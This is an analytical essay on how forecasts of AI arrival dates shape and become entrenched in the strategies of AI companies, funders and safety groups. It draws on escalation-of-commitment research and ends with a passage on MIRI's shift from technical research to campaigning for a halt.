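# How timeline assumptions become entrenched in AI organizations' strategies

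## How a forecast about AI becomes part of a plan

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. AI companies, the foundations that fund AI safety work, and the research and advocacy groups that carry it out all make such forecasts and plan around them. A group that expects very powerful AI in three years will hire, spend and lobby differently from one that expects it in thirty.

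Forecasts about AI have moved a long way since 2020, mostly toward earlier dates, so a plan that made sense under an old forecast may make little sense now. Some organizations notice and change course. In others the old forecast is entrenched, meaning that they keep it after relevant evidence has arrived, for reasons other than a judgment of that evidence. For example, a contract may have years to run, or the chief executive may have repeated the date too often to drop it. An entrenched forecast can as easily be too late as too early.

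### What a timeline states

A timeline means little unless the forecaster says what will arrive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters who follow the AI companies closely often use a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research and development, because AI that improves AI could quickly lead to everything else. Even a single term can have different definitions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the threshold for transformative AI roughly where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or where it has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chooses that point because it would disrupt any plan that had not yet produced its benefits.

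Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years. When AI reaches human level and how fast it then improves are separate questions, but the answers tend to go together. Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI comes later. If each improvement is hard and expensive to find, progress is slower both before and after human level. Companies will also probably automate the quickest feedback loops first, such as AI writing better AI software, and slower ones, such as making more chips, later.

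Nobody knows the date, so a timeline should be stated as a probability distribution over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and the mode is the single most likely year. The tails are the low-probability years at either end. For AI the late tail is long, which makes the median later than the mode. Ord's example is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, held in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still, so a planner who considered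 only the most likely term would ignore 65% of the distribution.

### The routes from forecast to plan

A forecast most directly enters a plan through the choice of projects. A doctorate, a new research field or a book takes years to have an effect, and most of that effect is lost if transformative AI comes first. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book. He later estimated that a book needs about five years to make a difference and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the project keeps 80% of its value. Forethought's note on leverage compares projects under scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high school and college students looks much better under the two later dates, as does backing a candidate for state office who might reach national office in time. Detailed plans for reducing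 risk with existing techniques look best under the 2027 date.

Hiring depends on the forecast. A research group that expects to have two years needs people who can already do the work, while one that expects fifteen can train students. The effect on spending is less obvious. A foundation that expects transformative AI in 2028 has a reason to spend fast, since a grant made afterward may have no effect. But Forethought points out that tens of billions of dollars are hard to use well at such short notice when skilled people, not money, are in short supply.

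The AI companies have far larger sums at stake. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) put the industry's capital spending for the year at perhaps $600 billion. To give investors a good return, the data centers would have to bring in about that much revenue every year. A company that signs a contract for a data center is betting on a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down, and its payments stay the same when the forecast changes.

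Organizations also share their forecasts with outsiders. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. By that it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Officials who believe such a forecast may write policy around the date, and a company that later revises it will have to explain the change.

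A forecast is hardest to spot in a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act (for example, to pause) only if a stated capability or risk threshold is reached. The promise may not contain a date, but it still depends on a belief about takeoff. A company that tests its models every few months has assumed that no model will go from harmless to dangerous between tests, and that somebody will have the safeguards ready when the threshold is reached.

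Unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making, according to a page from the American research institute RAND on its planning handbook, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The handbook, by James Dewar, sets out a remedy in five steps. Planners list the assumptions under a plan, then pick out those that are both vulnerable and load-bearing, meaning that the plan would change if a credible alternative replaced them. They choose signposts, which are events that would warn them that an assumption is failing. Then they take shaping actions to help the assumption hold, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway. Many of the beliefs about AI that organizations announce are not load-bearing in this sense, as some simple arithmetic shows.

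### Two projects

Suppose a group has to choose between two projects. Project A produces 1 unit of value after two years, and Project B produces 3 units after eight. Either is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it produces that value.

| Chance of arrival within 2 years | Chance of arrival within 8 years | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
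| 30% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With a 5% chance of arrival within two years and 30% within eight, B is worth 3 × 0.70 = 2.1 and A is worth 0.95. If those chances are instead 30% and 80%, B is worth 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 and A is worth 0.7. Replacing one credible timeline forecast with the other therefore reverses this group's choice.

How far the forecast must move to change the decision depends on where it starts. B is the better project as long as its chance of succeeding is more than a third of A's. If the chance of arrival within two years stays at 5%, the chance within eight years can rise from 30% to 68% and B is still better. If the two-year chance is 30%, a rise in the eight-year chance from 75% to 80% reverses the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that precise timelines matter little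 for action, while big jumps in the chance of something drastic within a few years can matter a lot. That is usually right, but the group at 75% is an exception, because a small change in its forecast is enough to matter.

Planning around a single date does more damage than a small error in the probabilities. Suppose the forecast in the last row has a median of five years. A group that treats the median as a deadline will value A at 1 and B at 0, when the real values are 0.7 and 0.6. It will drop B with more confidence than the forecast justifies, and it will see little reason to reconsider when the forecast changes.

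### The leverage argument

Some groups deliberately plan around a scenario they consider unlikely, because work done now would matter more if it happened. Suppose work matters ten times as much if transformative AI comes soon. At a probability of 10%, short timelines get a weight of 0.10 × 10 = 1.0, against 0.9 for all other scenarios combined, so the group should plan for short timelines. At 50%, the weights are 5.0 and 0.5, and the group should still plan for short timelines. The forecast can therefore move back and forth between 10% and 50% without giving the group a reason to change its plan. An outsider who saw only the changing forecast and the unchanged plan would probably mistake this for stubbornness.

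With a multiplier of ten, short timelines stop dominating once their probability falls below 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a multiplier of three, they stop dominating below 25%. The plan therefore depends heavily on the multiplier. If the forecast stays at 10%, cutting the multiplier from ten to three reduces the weight of short-timeline worlds from 1.0 to 0.3, against 0.9 for the others. A group that defends its plan by leverage has to explain where its multiplier came from, and there is much less evidence about the multiplier than about the progress of AI.

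Kokotajlo's *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* raised the basic point in 2020 that if timelines are short, fewer people will have worked on AI safety by the time it matters, so each of them counts for more. *Timelines to what?*, an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, adds Greenblatt's point that work is easier to aim if powerful AI comes soon, because people probably already know which companies will build it, with what techniques and under which political leaders. Forethought is less convinced that short timelines offer more leverage, because longer ones leave more time for money and understanding to grow. It thinks researchers who can start now probably have the most leverage if AI arrives toward the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders if it arrives toward the long end.

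The Coefficient Giving essay also gives an example in which leverage decides the choice. Somebody is considering whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make each later year of work 40% more valuable. With a median date of the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work valued at 1 each equal five years valued at 1.4 each. The essay then weights the years by when the important decisions about AI will fall, with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Counting through 2036, after which the degree makes no difference, getting the degree scores 63 points and skipping it scores 60.

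The author then adjusts for leverage by tripling the weight of the years before 2029 and dividing the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the degree loses by about 61 to 87. The forecast of AI capabilities is the same as in the previous calculation, so the change comes entirely from the multipliers. The author derived them by crudely reusing answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey, and admits that they are quite possibly "totally wrong".

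### A test for entrenchment

An unchanged plan is therefore weak evidence by itself. A timeline assumption is entrenched only if the plan depended on it, relevant evidence arrived, and the plan stayed the same, or changed late, for reasons other than that evidence.

Plans often fail to qualify for ordinary reasons. The group may be far from its break-even point, or it may be relying on leverage. The evidence may also bear on something else, as when a disappointing product launch reveals a good deal about one company's product but perhaps very little about when transformative AI will arrive. Or people inside the group may have judged the evidence weak, which still counts as evaluating it even if they were mistaken.

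Switching costs are harder to classify. If leaving a contract would cost more than the better plan would gain, staying is sensible. That decision no longer depends on the timeline, though the decision to sign did. A review should therefore examine the decision to sign and whether the organization could have arranged a cheaper exit.

Public strategy papers, budgets and dated posts show what an organization said it believed, what it did next and what reason it gave. They usually don't reveal its motives, because organizations write for donors, recruits and regulators, and company leaders have an incentive to hype their own work, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. Often there is no official forecast to compare with a plan. Redwood Research knew of only one AI company with an official AGI timeline, Anthropic. For the others, a reader has to rely on executives' remarks or infer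 a timeline from what the company bought.

The date in a famous scenario can mislead readers about what its writers expected. AI 2027 is a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, but its writers did not expect a superhuman coder until a year and a half after the date in the story, as Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

So neither silence nor a confident public date proves much. Better evidence comes from an organization that said in advance what would change its mind, or from people who later admit that they held on to a forecast too long. An organization that publicly revises its forecast but keeps the budget built on the old one also provides evidence, unless leverage explains the unchanged budget. Even then, a reader can usually say only that the record is consistent with entrenchment.

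### How forecasts moved from 2020 to 2026

Whether a change came late depends on what careful people believed at the time. In 2020, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By the start of 2025, it was July 2031. The Metaculus definition of AGI is awkward because it includes robotic skills that an AI researcher would not need and leaves out long projects and original insight. But other groups' forecast dates also moved closer. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave even odds that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the median answer was 2060.

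Superforecasters were more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term mainly for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a separate 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

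Forecast timelines were shortest in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wiblin gives several reasons why they then lengthened. Companies had trained these models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. More than two thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which the world's chip supply would soon limit. By January 2026 the Metaculus median had moved back to November 2033.

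Greenblatt explained one such revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The reasoning relies on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a human professional would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt had thought that models might plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but too slow to reach eight hours by then. Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. This forecast is a clear example of one that has not become entrenched, because Greenblatt changed it in response to evidence and published the evidence, the model and the size of the change.

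In 2026 forecasts reversed direction again and became shorter. Coding agents had improved enough over the winter that programmers handed them whole projects, and AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected. One argument for longer timelines also weakened when Redwood Research found that the cost of having AI complete METR's tasks had stayed near 3% of the cost of a person, regardless of how long the models spent on reasoning. Wiblin, who had relied on that argument in January, partly withdrew it in July and shortened the forecast by about a year. In November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went much further and forecast that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

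Many credible forecasters do not expect AGI for decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The bar was high, since the AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of a person. But the same panel expected near-term progress to be too slow. Experts forecast that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

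Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers long associated with 80,000 Hours, has done the broadest scoring of AI forecasts so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

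Todd's own forecasts fell short too. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did, but the best models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known prize questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

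Most of these misses have the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so a forecaster who got that wrong would get most of the list wrong. Most forecasters were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect yet. Forecasts over a shorter span have also been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

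Before 2025, forecasts moved earlier by decades with little reversal, so an organization whose 2024 budget still assumed the 2020 dates needed to justify them. The case for faulting an organization that kept its old dates is much weaker for 2025 and early 2026. The Metaculus median moved later by about two and a half years, while other forecasts moved later and then earlier again within months. An organization that changed course each time would have paid for two changes and ended up near where it began. Todd's experience gives a rough idea of how much delay to allow. In March 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts took a middle position, which Todd had corrected by the end of the year. That took about nine months for one person, and an organization with staff to move and contracts to honor might reasonably need longer.

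## What research on organizations says about persisting with failing plans

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after signs that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to make decisions for invented companies, and sometimes by following real banks and construction projects. Their work suggests who will be slow to give up a failing plan and what might help them do so sooner. But the experiment that started the field has replicated only in part, and some of the persistence that looks stubborn may have been sensible.

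### Staw's funding experiment

In 1976 the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy", an experiment with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each student read about a company with falling earnings whose directors had decided to put an extra $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the story, the student could split another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million the student gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

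About half of the students chose which division received the first $10 million. The others read that another financial officer had chosen. Staw also varied the five years of results. In the good version, the funded division had returned to profit while the other had declined further. In the bad version, these results were reversed. Staw used the same figures in both versions and swapped the divisions' names, so the results didn't reflect the quality of any student's choice.

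The students wrote their names on every page, so their decisions were not anonymous. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) describe this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* as a way to reinforce the students' sense of responsibility. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who worked from Staw's own case materials, say in *Escalation Bias* that the names were for matching the two parts of each student's answers.

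In Staw's experiment, bad results raised investment mainly among students who had made the first decision themselves. After bad results, these students put 64.8% of the new money, about $13.0 million, back into the same division, compared with 46.0%, or $9.2 million, after good results. Students who had inherited the first decision put back an average of about $9.4 million after bad results and $8.4 million after good ones. These two averages are estimates calculated from the test statistics reprinted in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), assuming groups of equal size. Staw concluded that the students who had made the first decision were trying to justify it by making it succeed.

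### From one decision to a whole organization

In a 1981 review, Staw fitted this result into a broader model with four influences on commitment: the wish to justify past decisions, norms that favor consistency, the perceived chance of future returns, and the perceived value of those returns. A person who looked only ahead would consider just the last two, because the others come from the past or from other people's expectations.

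People want to justify their decisions both to believe they are competent and to look competent to a boss or a board. In 1979, Fox and Staw studied the need to look competent, using students who played administrators. Those in a "trapped" position, with an insecure job and a policy that others had resisted, stuck to the policy more firmly than those whose position was safe.

Norms of consistency lead people to admire leaders who stick with a plan. In an experiment by Staw and Jerry Ross, people rated an administrator who had either kept to one policy or tried several, and who had either succeeded or failed in the end. They gave the highest ratings to the administrator who persisted through bad results and finally succeeded. A chief executive who expects to be judged this way has a reason to persist that is unrelated to the plan's prospects.

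These influences can also reinforce one another, since one way to justify a past decision is to raise the estimated chance that it will still succeed. Questionnaire studies of sunk costs, meaning money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered, found that people who had already paid for a project gave it better odds than people who had not. In later experiments, people responsible for a failing decision judged the information they had found as more favorable to continuing than other people did, although they had not searched more selectively for supporting information. For an AI organization, this would mean that staff with an entrenched timeline read the same papers and benchmark results as everyone else but see less reason to change.

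Ross and Staw later looked for the same forces outside the laboratory, most famously at the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. In 1966 its owner expected to build it for about $75 million. By the time the owner abandoned it in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion and the plant had never operated commercially. Ross and Staw traced the persistence first to the project's economics, then to managers' need to defend their earlier decisions, and later to the company itself, whose finances had come to depend on finishing the plant. The company got out only through a settlement with New York State that let it recover much of its loss from customers. One case cannot show which force mattered most, but this one shows that people can recognize a failure years before their organization can afford to act on it.

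*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes a more common version of the problem. Planners underestimate a project's cost, and approval and funding lock in that estimate. More and more money then goes into closing the gap between the estimate and the real cost.

### Responsibility, reputation and preference

By 2012 researchers had proposed far more causes of escalation than they had compared. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis to see which causes and theories held up. It found that a threat to the decision-maker's ego was one of the strongest drivers, with people persisting to save face or protect their reputation. This fits Staw's account better than the idea that escalation is mainly a miscalculation.

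The meta-analysis also addressed a serious problem with the 1976 design. Students who chose a division presumably chose the one they thought had better prospects, while those who inherited the choice would only sometimes have agreed with it. The responsible students might therefore have invested more because they still liked the division. Sleesman and colleagues found that such preferences had a small effect, too weak to account for the whole effect of responsibility.

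Their data contained a problem for the responsibility account too, as Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) point out in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*. Escalation was no greater in studies where subjects made the first decision than in studies that merely assigned it to them. If responsibility drives escalation, escalation should be greater when subjects actually made the decision.

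Doerflinger and colleagues tested, with real money at stake, whether people persist more when they are responsible for the earlier investments. In the first of three experiments, 51 people played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. At each stage, a player could spend points to reveal another card or quit and keep the remaining points. The number of points required doubled each time, from 10 to 160. In half of the rounds, the computer had already made the opening investments. Players were more likely to keep investing when they had made the earlier investments themselves, even after the analysis accounted for the odds of losing. They were less likely to continue as the number of past investments grew. This does not fit a simple sunk-cost explanation, though the rising number of points needed for the next card could also explain it.

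The later experiments added, for comparison, rounds in which an algorithm had made the earlier investments optimally. Players still reinvested more after their own decisions, so responsibility was making their choices worse. Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains also made players more likely to continue. But players who weren't responsible for the earlier investments were more likely to quit rounds that were worth continuing. A newcomer with no stake in a plan may therefore abandon it too soon.

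### A mixed record of replication

Research since 1976 has given little support to the claim that bad news increases commitment. In the 1980s, Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Armstrong and colleagues report that Singer and Singer's 96 subjects reinvested 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

Armstrong and colleagues then replaced the research budget with an advertising or product-design budget and ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom had made the first decision themselves. On average across the comparisons, the students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Bad results raised investment in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither increase was statistically significant.

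In Economics and Business Review (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers report a replication with 365 Polish speakers. They found no escalation, as subjects gave more money to the more promising division. But the team left out a step in which Staw's students who had made the first choice themselves explained it in writing. Omitting that step could have made the choice feel less like the subjects' own.

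Dhanda and colleagues ran the closest replication. They used the original materials with 400 Americans recruited online and registered their analysis in advance.

| Who made the first decision | Results | Staw (1976) | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Bad | $13.0 million | $8.4 million |
| The subject | Good | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Somebody else | Bad | about $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
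| Somebody else | Good | about $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

Responsibility raised investment in both studies, by a similar amount relative to the spread of the answers. But the results had the opposite effect in the replication, where people put more money into a division that was doing well, as a sensible investor might. Responsibility also made no more difference in the replication after bad results than after good ones.

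This suggests a weaker claim than the one usually attributed to Staw. People seem to favor courses of action they chose themselves, which slows their response to bad news, but they do not reliably invest more because the news is bad. Wider research on sunk costs is consistent with this. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes found clear evidence that past spending influences later decisions, by an amount that depends on the kind of decision. For AI timelines, it is safer to expect that forecasters will revise their own forecasts too little. There is much less reason to expect them to become more committed to a forecast when evidence goes against it.

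### When persisting is sensible

Continuing a project after bad news can also be correct. Suppose a project needs another $30 million and has a 40% chance of producing something worth $100 million. Finishing it has an expected gain of $10 million, no matter how much the company has already spent. If bad news cuts the chance to 25%, finishing has an expected loss of $5 million, and the company should normally stop.

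But if cancelling would cost $8 million in penalties, finishing the project would lose less on average. If instead another six months of work, costing $3 million, would reveal whether the project will succeed, the company could spend the $30 million only in the 25% of cases where it pays off. That is worth 0.25 × $70 million, or $17.5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $14.5 million after subtracting the $3 million. An outsider would see a company putting more money into a project that had just received bad news.

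Economists call the right to wait and decide later a real option. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a meta-analysis by Desai and Chulkov, applies this idea to corporate information systems projects, which often run over time and over budget. Desai and Chulkov build separate models of irrational and rational escalation instead of treating every overrun as the result of bias.

Michael Bowen made a related objection to the laboratory work in 1987, arguing that many supposed errors were really dilemmas because the feedback was ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues apply this to Staw's 1976 experiment, in which students could not calculate the return on another dollar invested in either division. Five bad years might have meant that a division was hopeless or that it had not yet had enough money, so a student could defend either allocation. In Armstrong and colleagues' own product-design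 experiment, 61% of the 127 subjects said they would have liked more information.

Persistence can also be sensible for a manager but bad for the organization. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may support a project until it succeeds. The manager may understand the evidence. Under the test in the previous section, an assumption that survives for this reason is entrenched, but one is not entrenched merely because a company pays for six more months to learn whether its project works.

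### What reduces escalation

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce persistence with failing plans in 1992, again with students making business decisions. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had made the decision, telling people they would be judged on how they made the decision and not on how it turned out, and having them set minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy to follow if results fell short.

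Two later experiments cast doubt on the remedy of judging the process. The first used materials as close as possible to the originals, and the second used a stronger manipulation and more subjects. In both, neither accountability for the process nor accountability for the outcome made any difference. The experiments did not test minimum targets. The argument for targets is that people who set one decide what will count as failure before they have a failure to explain away.

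In 2002, Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied remedies for escalation using a bank's records of its business loans. When a borrower's condition worsened, the loan officer was supposed to lower the borrower's risk rating, and a bad enough rating brought closer monitoring or a new officer. Both measures reduced escalation. But because officers set the ratings themselves, some avoided the measures by not downgrading borrowers who were getting worse, which left them free to keep lending.

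An AI organization could make the same mistake. Suppose a lab promises to review its strategy when a model reaches a stated capability, but the team that wants to keep the current strategy decides whether the model has reached it. The team can interpret the threshold in its own favor, or replace the test with a harder one, without breaking the promise. Minimum targets are more useful when someone outside the team checks whether they have been met.

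The evidence is better for changing the people in charge. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for bad loans and larger write-offs. The new managers had not made the loans, so they had less reason to defend them. They also had a self-serving reason to recognize losses early, which means that faster write-offs are not always more accurate. Their predecessors would take the blame for the losses, and any later improvement would look like the new managers' own work.

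Other evidence on replacement is less clear. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two of Staw and Ross's prescriptions in a working organization. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but none for reducing the risk of project failure. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the three researchers found no escalation in that study and thought this might be because the decision was familiar to the staff. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2022 study of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. It classes the outcome as mixed because the first of two experiments found no evidence of stability over time.

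An organization's last mistake may also affect how long it persists with a failing plan. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that having persisted with a failing project and having abandoned a promising one too soon had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to the next project. Two funders could therefore respond differently to the same new forecast if one had once moved too late on AI and the other too early.

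### Structural inertia and path dependence

Escalation research starts with people who have a reason to defend a choice they made. But organizations can also hold on to old assumptions after everyone who chose them has left.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of structural inertia in 1984 to explain why organizations are hard to change. Customers, funders and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organizations meet these demands by doing the same things in the same way, so those that survive tend to be hard to change. Inertia here means reorganizing more slowly than conditions change, so an organization can be reforming energetically and still fall behind.

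This theory makes some predictions that escalation does not. Older and larger organizations would change more slowly, whoever leads them. Core features, such as the stated mission and the kind of expertise an organization relies on, would change more slowly than outer ones. Changing the core would also be dangerous even when the change is right, because the organization temporarily loses the routines that made it reliable. An AI safety group might therefore rewrite its public forecast in a week but take years to replace a research program if the new one requires different people. A new director could help the group revise its forecast but do little to speed up the change in research.

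Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch set out a theory of organizational path dependence in 2009. A path begins with a choice that may seem minor, made when many options are open. Each step then makes another step in the same direction more attractive. People coordinate around the choice, gain skill in it, buy things that work with it, and expect others to stick with it. Eventually the alternatives become too expensive or people stop considering them, and the organization is locked in.

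Escalation begins when a plan seems to be failing, but lock-in can develop while everything is going well, and nobody may notice it until conditions change. The remedies also differ. Replacing the leader leaves the skills, contracts and matching investments in place, so to end lock-in the organization has to interrupt whatever keeps reinforcing the choice. If a company orders chips based on a forecast, builds data centers to hold them, and then signs customers to pay for the data centers, a new chief executive inherits those commitments.

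The two theories are harder to test than escalation because they mostly predict that things will stay the same, and a good forecast would often stay the same too. They are useful when persistence is more closely related to the organization's size or chain of commitments than to the people who made the original decision.

### What carries over to AI timelines

Subjects in laboratory experiments learn that they are failing. In Staw's experiment, for example, students saw five years of losses in the division they had funded and profits in the other. AI organizations almost never get feedback that clear about their timelines.

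Suppose a forecaster starts by giving two views a 50% probability each. On the faster view, transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and on the slower view the chance is 5%. The probability of the faster view should fall only to 41% after two years without transformative AI, and to 30% after five. A group that planned around the faster view and kept much of its plan after five such years might look like one of Staw's subjects even though it was updating correctly.

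Evidence from benchmarks, revenue and research speed arrives sooner, but people disagree about what it means for the date. Everybody can see when a forecast was too early, because the date passes without the AI arriving. Conclusive proof that a forecast was too late comes only when the AI arrives, and by then it is of little use for planning. An organization could therefore spend years escalating its commitment to a plan based on a forecast that is too late, without facing anything as embarrassing as a missed deadline.

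With those limits, the research gives some predictions to check against the record of AI organizations.

People responsible for a forecast will probably revise it less than colleagues who saw the same evidence. This prediction has the best experimental support, since the responsibility effect survived in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues and appeared again when real money was at stake. The comparison with colleagues is needed because a small revision may only reflect weak evidence. The person who made the forecast may also revise it less because they know better than anyone else what it already took into account.

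New leaders are likely to revise plans more than the people they replace. The record of the California banks supports this, but boards often appoint a new leader because they already want a change, and in those cases the decision to revise came before the appointment. The poker experiments are also a reason not to assume the newcomer's forecast is better.

Public promises about a date or a result probably slow revision. There is less direct evidence for this, so the inference rests mainly on the findings about reputation and on people's admiration for consistent leaders. A public promise to follow a procedure, such as publishing a new forecast every quarter, probably has the opposite effect, because failing to revise would then be embarrassing.

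Setting targets in advance should help an organization revise a failing plan sooner, provided that the people who want to keep the plan do not also decide whether it has met them. An organization that missed a target and then redefined it would be repeating what the loan officers did.

If inertia and path dependence also contribute, stated forecasts should change before budgets, and budgets before long-term contracts. The delay should be longest in large organizations whose investments depend on one another, even if their current leaders had no part in the original forecast.

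## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from research to a campaign for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI since about 2003. For most of that time it mainly did technical research, but it now campaigns for governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. During this shift, it gave up two beliefs its plans had depended on and kept two others. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether the evidence justified keeping them.

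### Why the theory had to come first

MIRI researched alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its research was based on a belief about takeoff more than about dates. MIRI expected AI of roughly human ability to lead quickly to AI far beyond it, a view it restated in 2025 in *The Problem*.

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by building it, seeing how it fails and fixing it. A fast takeoff would leave no time for that. A system below human level might be too weak to fail in the ways that matter, and a few months later its successor could be too powerful to correct. Researchers would therefore need a theory of alignment before anyone built that successor, and developing the theory might take years.

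On this view, waiting for a reliable date would be a mistake. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that people who did not act while still uncertain would, at best, act too late to help much.

The argument in *The Problem* depends on a fast takeoff, at least if it is to support as much confidence in disaster as MIRI has. One reader asked whether its conclusion would still hold if researchers had three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent. The reader thought this would make it much harder to judge whether AI would take over.

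### What MIRI published about dates

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had overtaken the best human professionals within months and without a new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI wrote that its researchers had no consensus on a date, and that their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not having arrived by, for example, 2035. It published no individual estimates, although Yudkowsky later criticized the funder Open Philanthropy for a forecast he considered too late.

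In January 2024, MIRI reported its researchers' AGI timelines in a footnote to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It had polled most of them the previous fall, using a definition of AGI from Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most respondents predicted less than ten years, and one predicted 52. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two and said it would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

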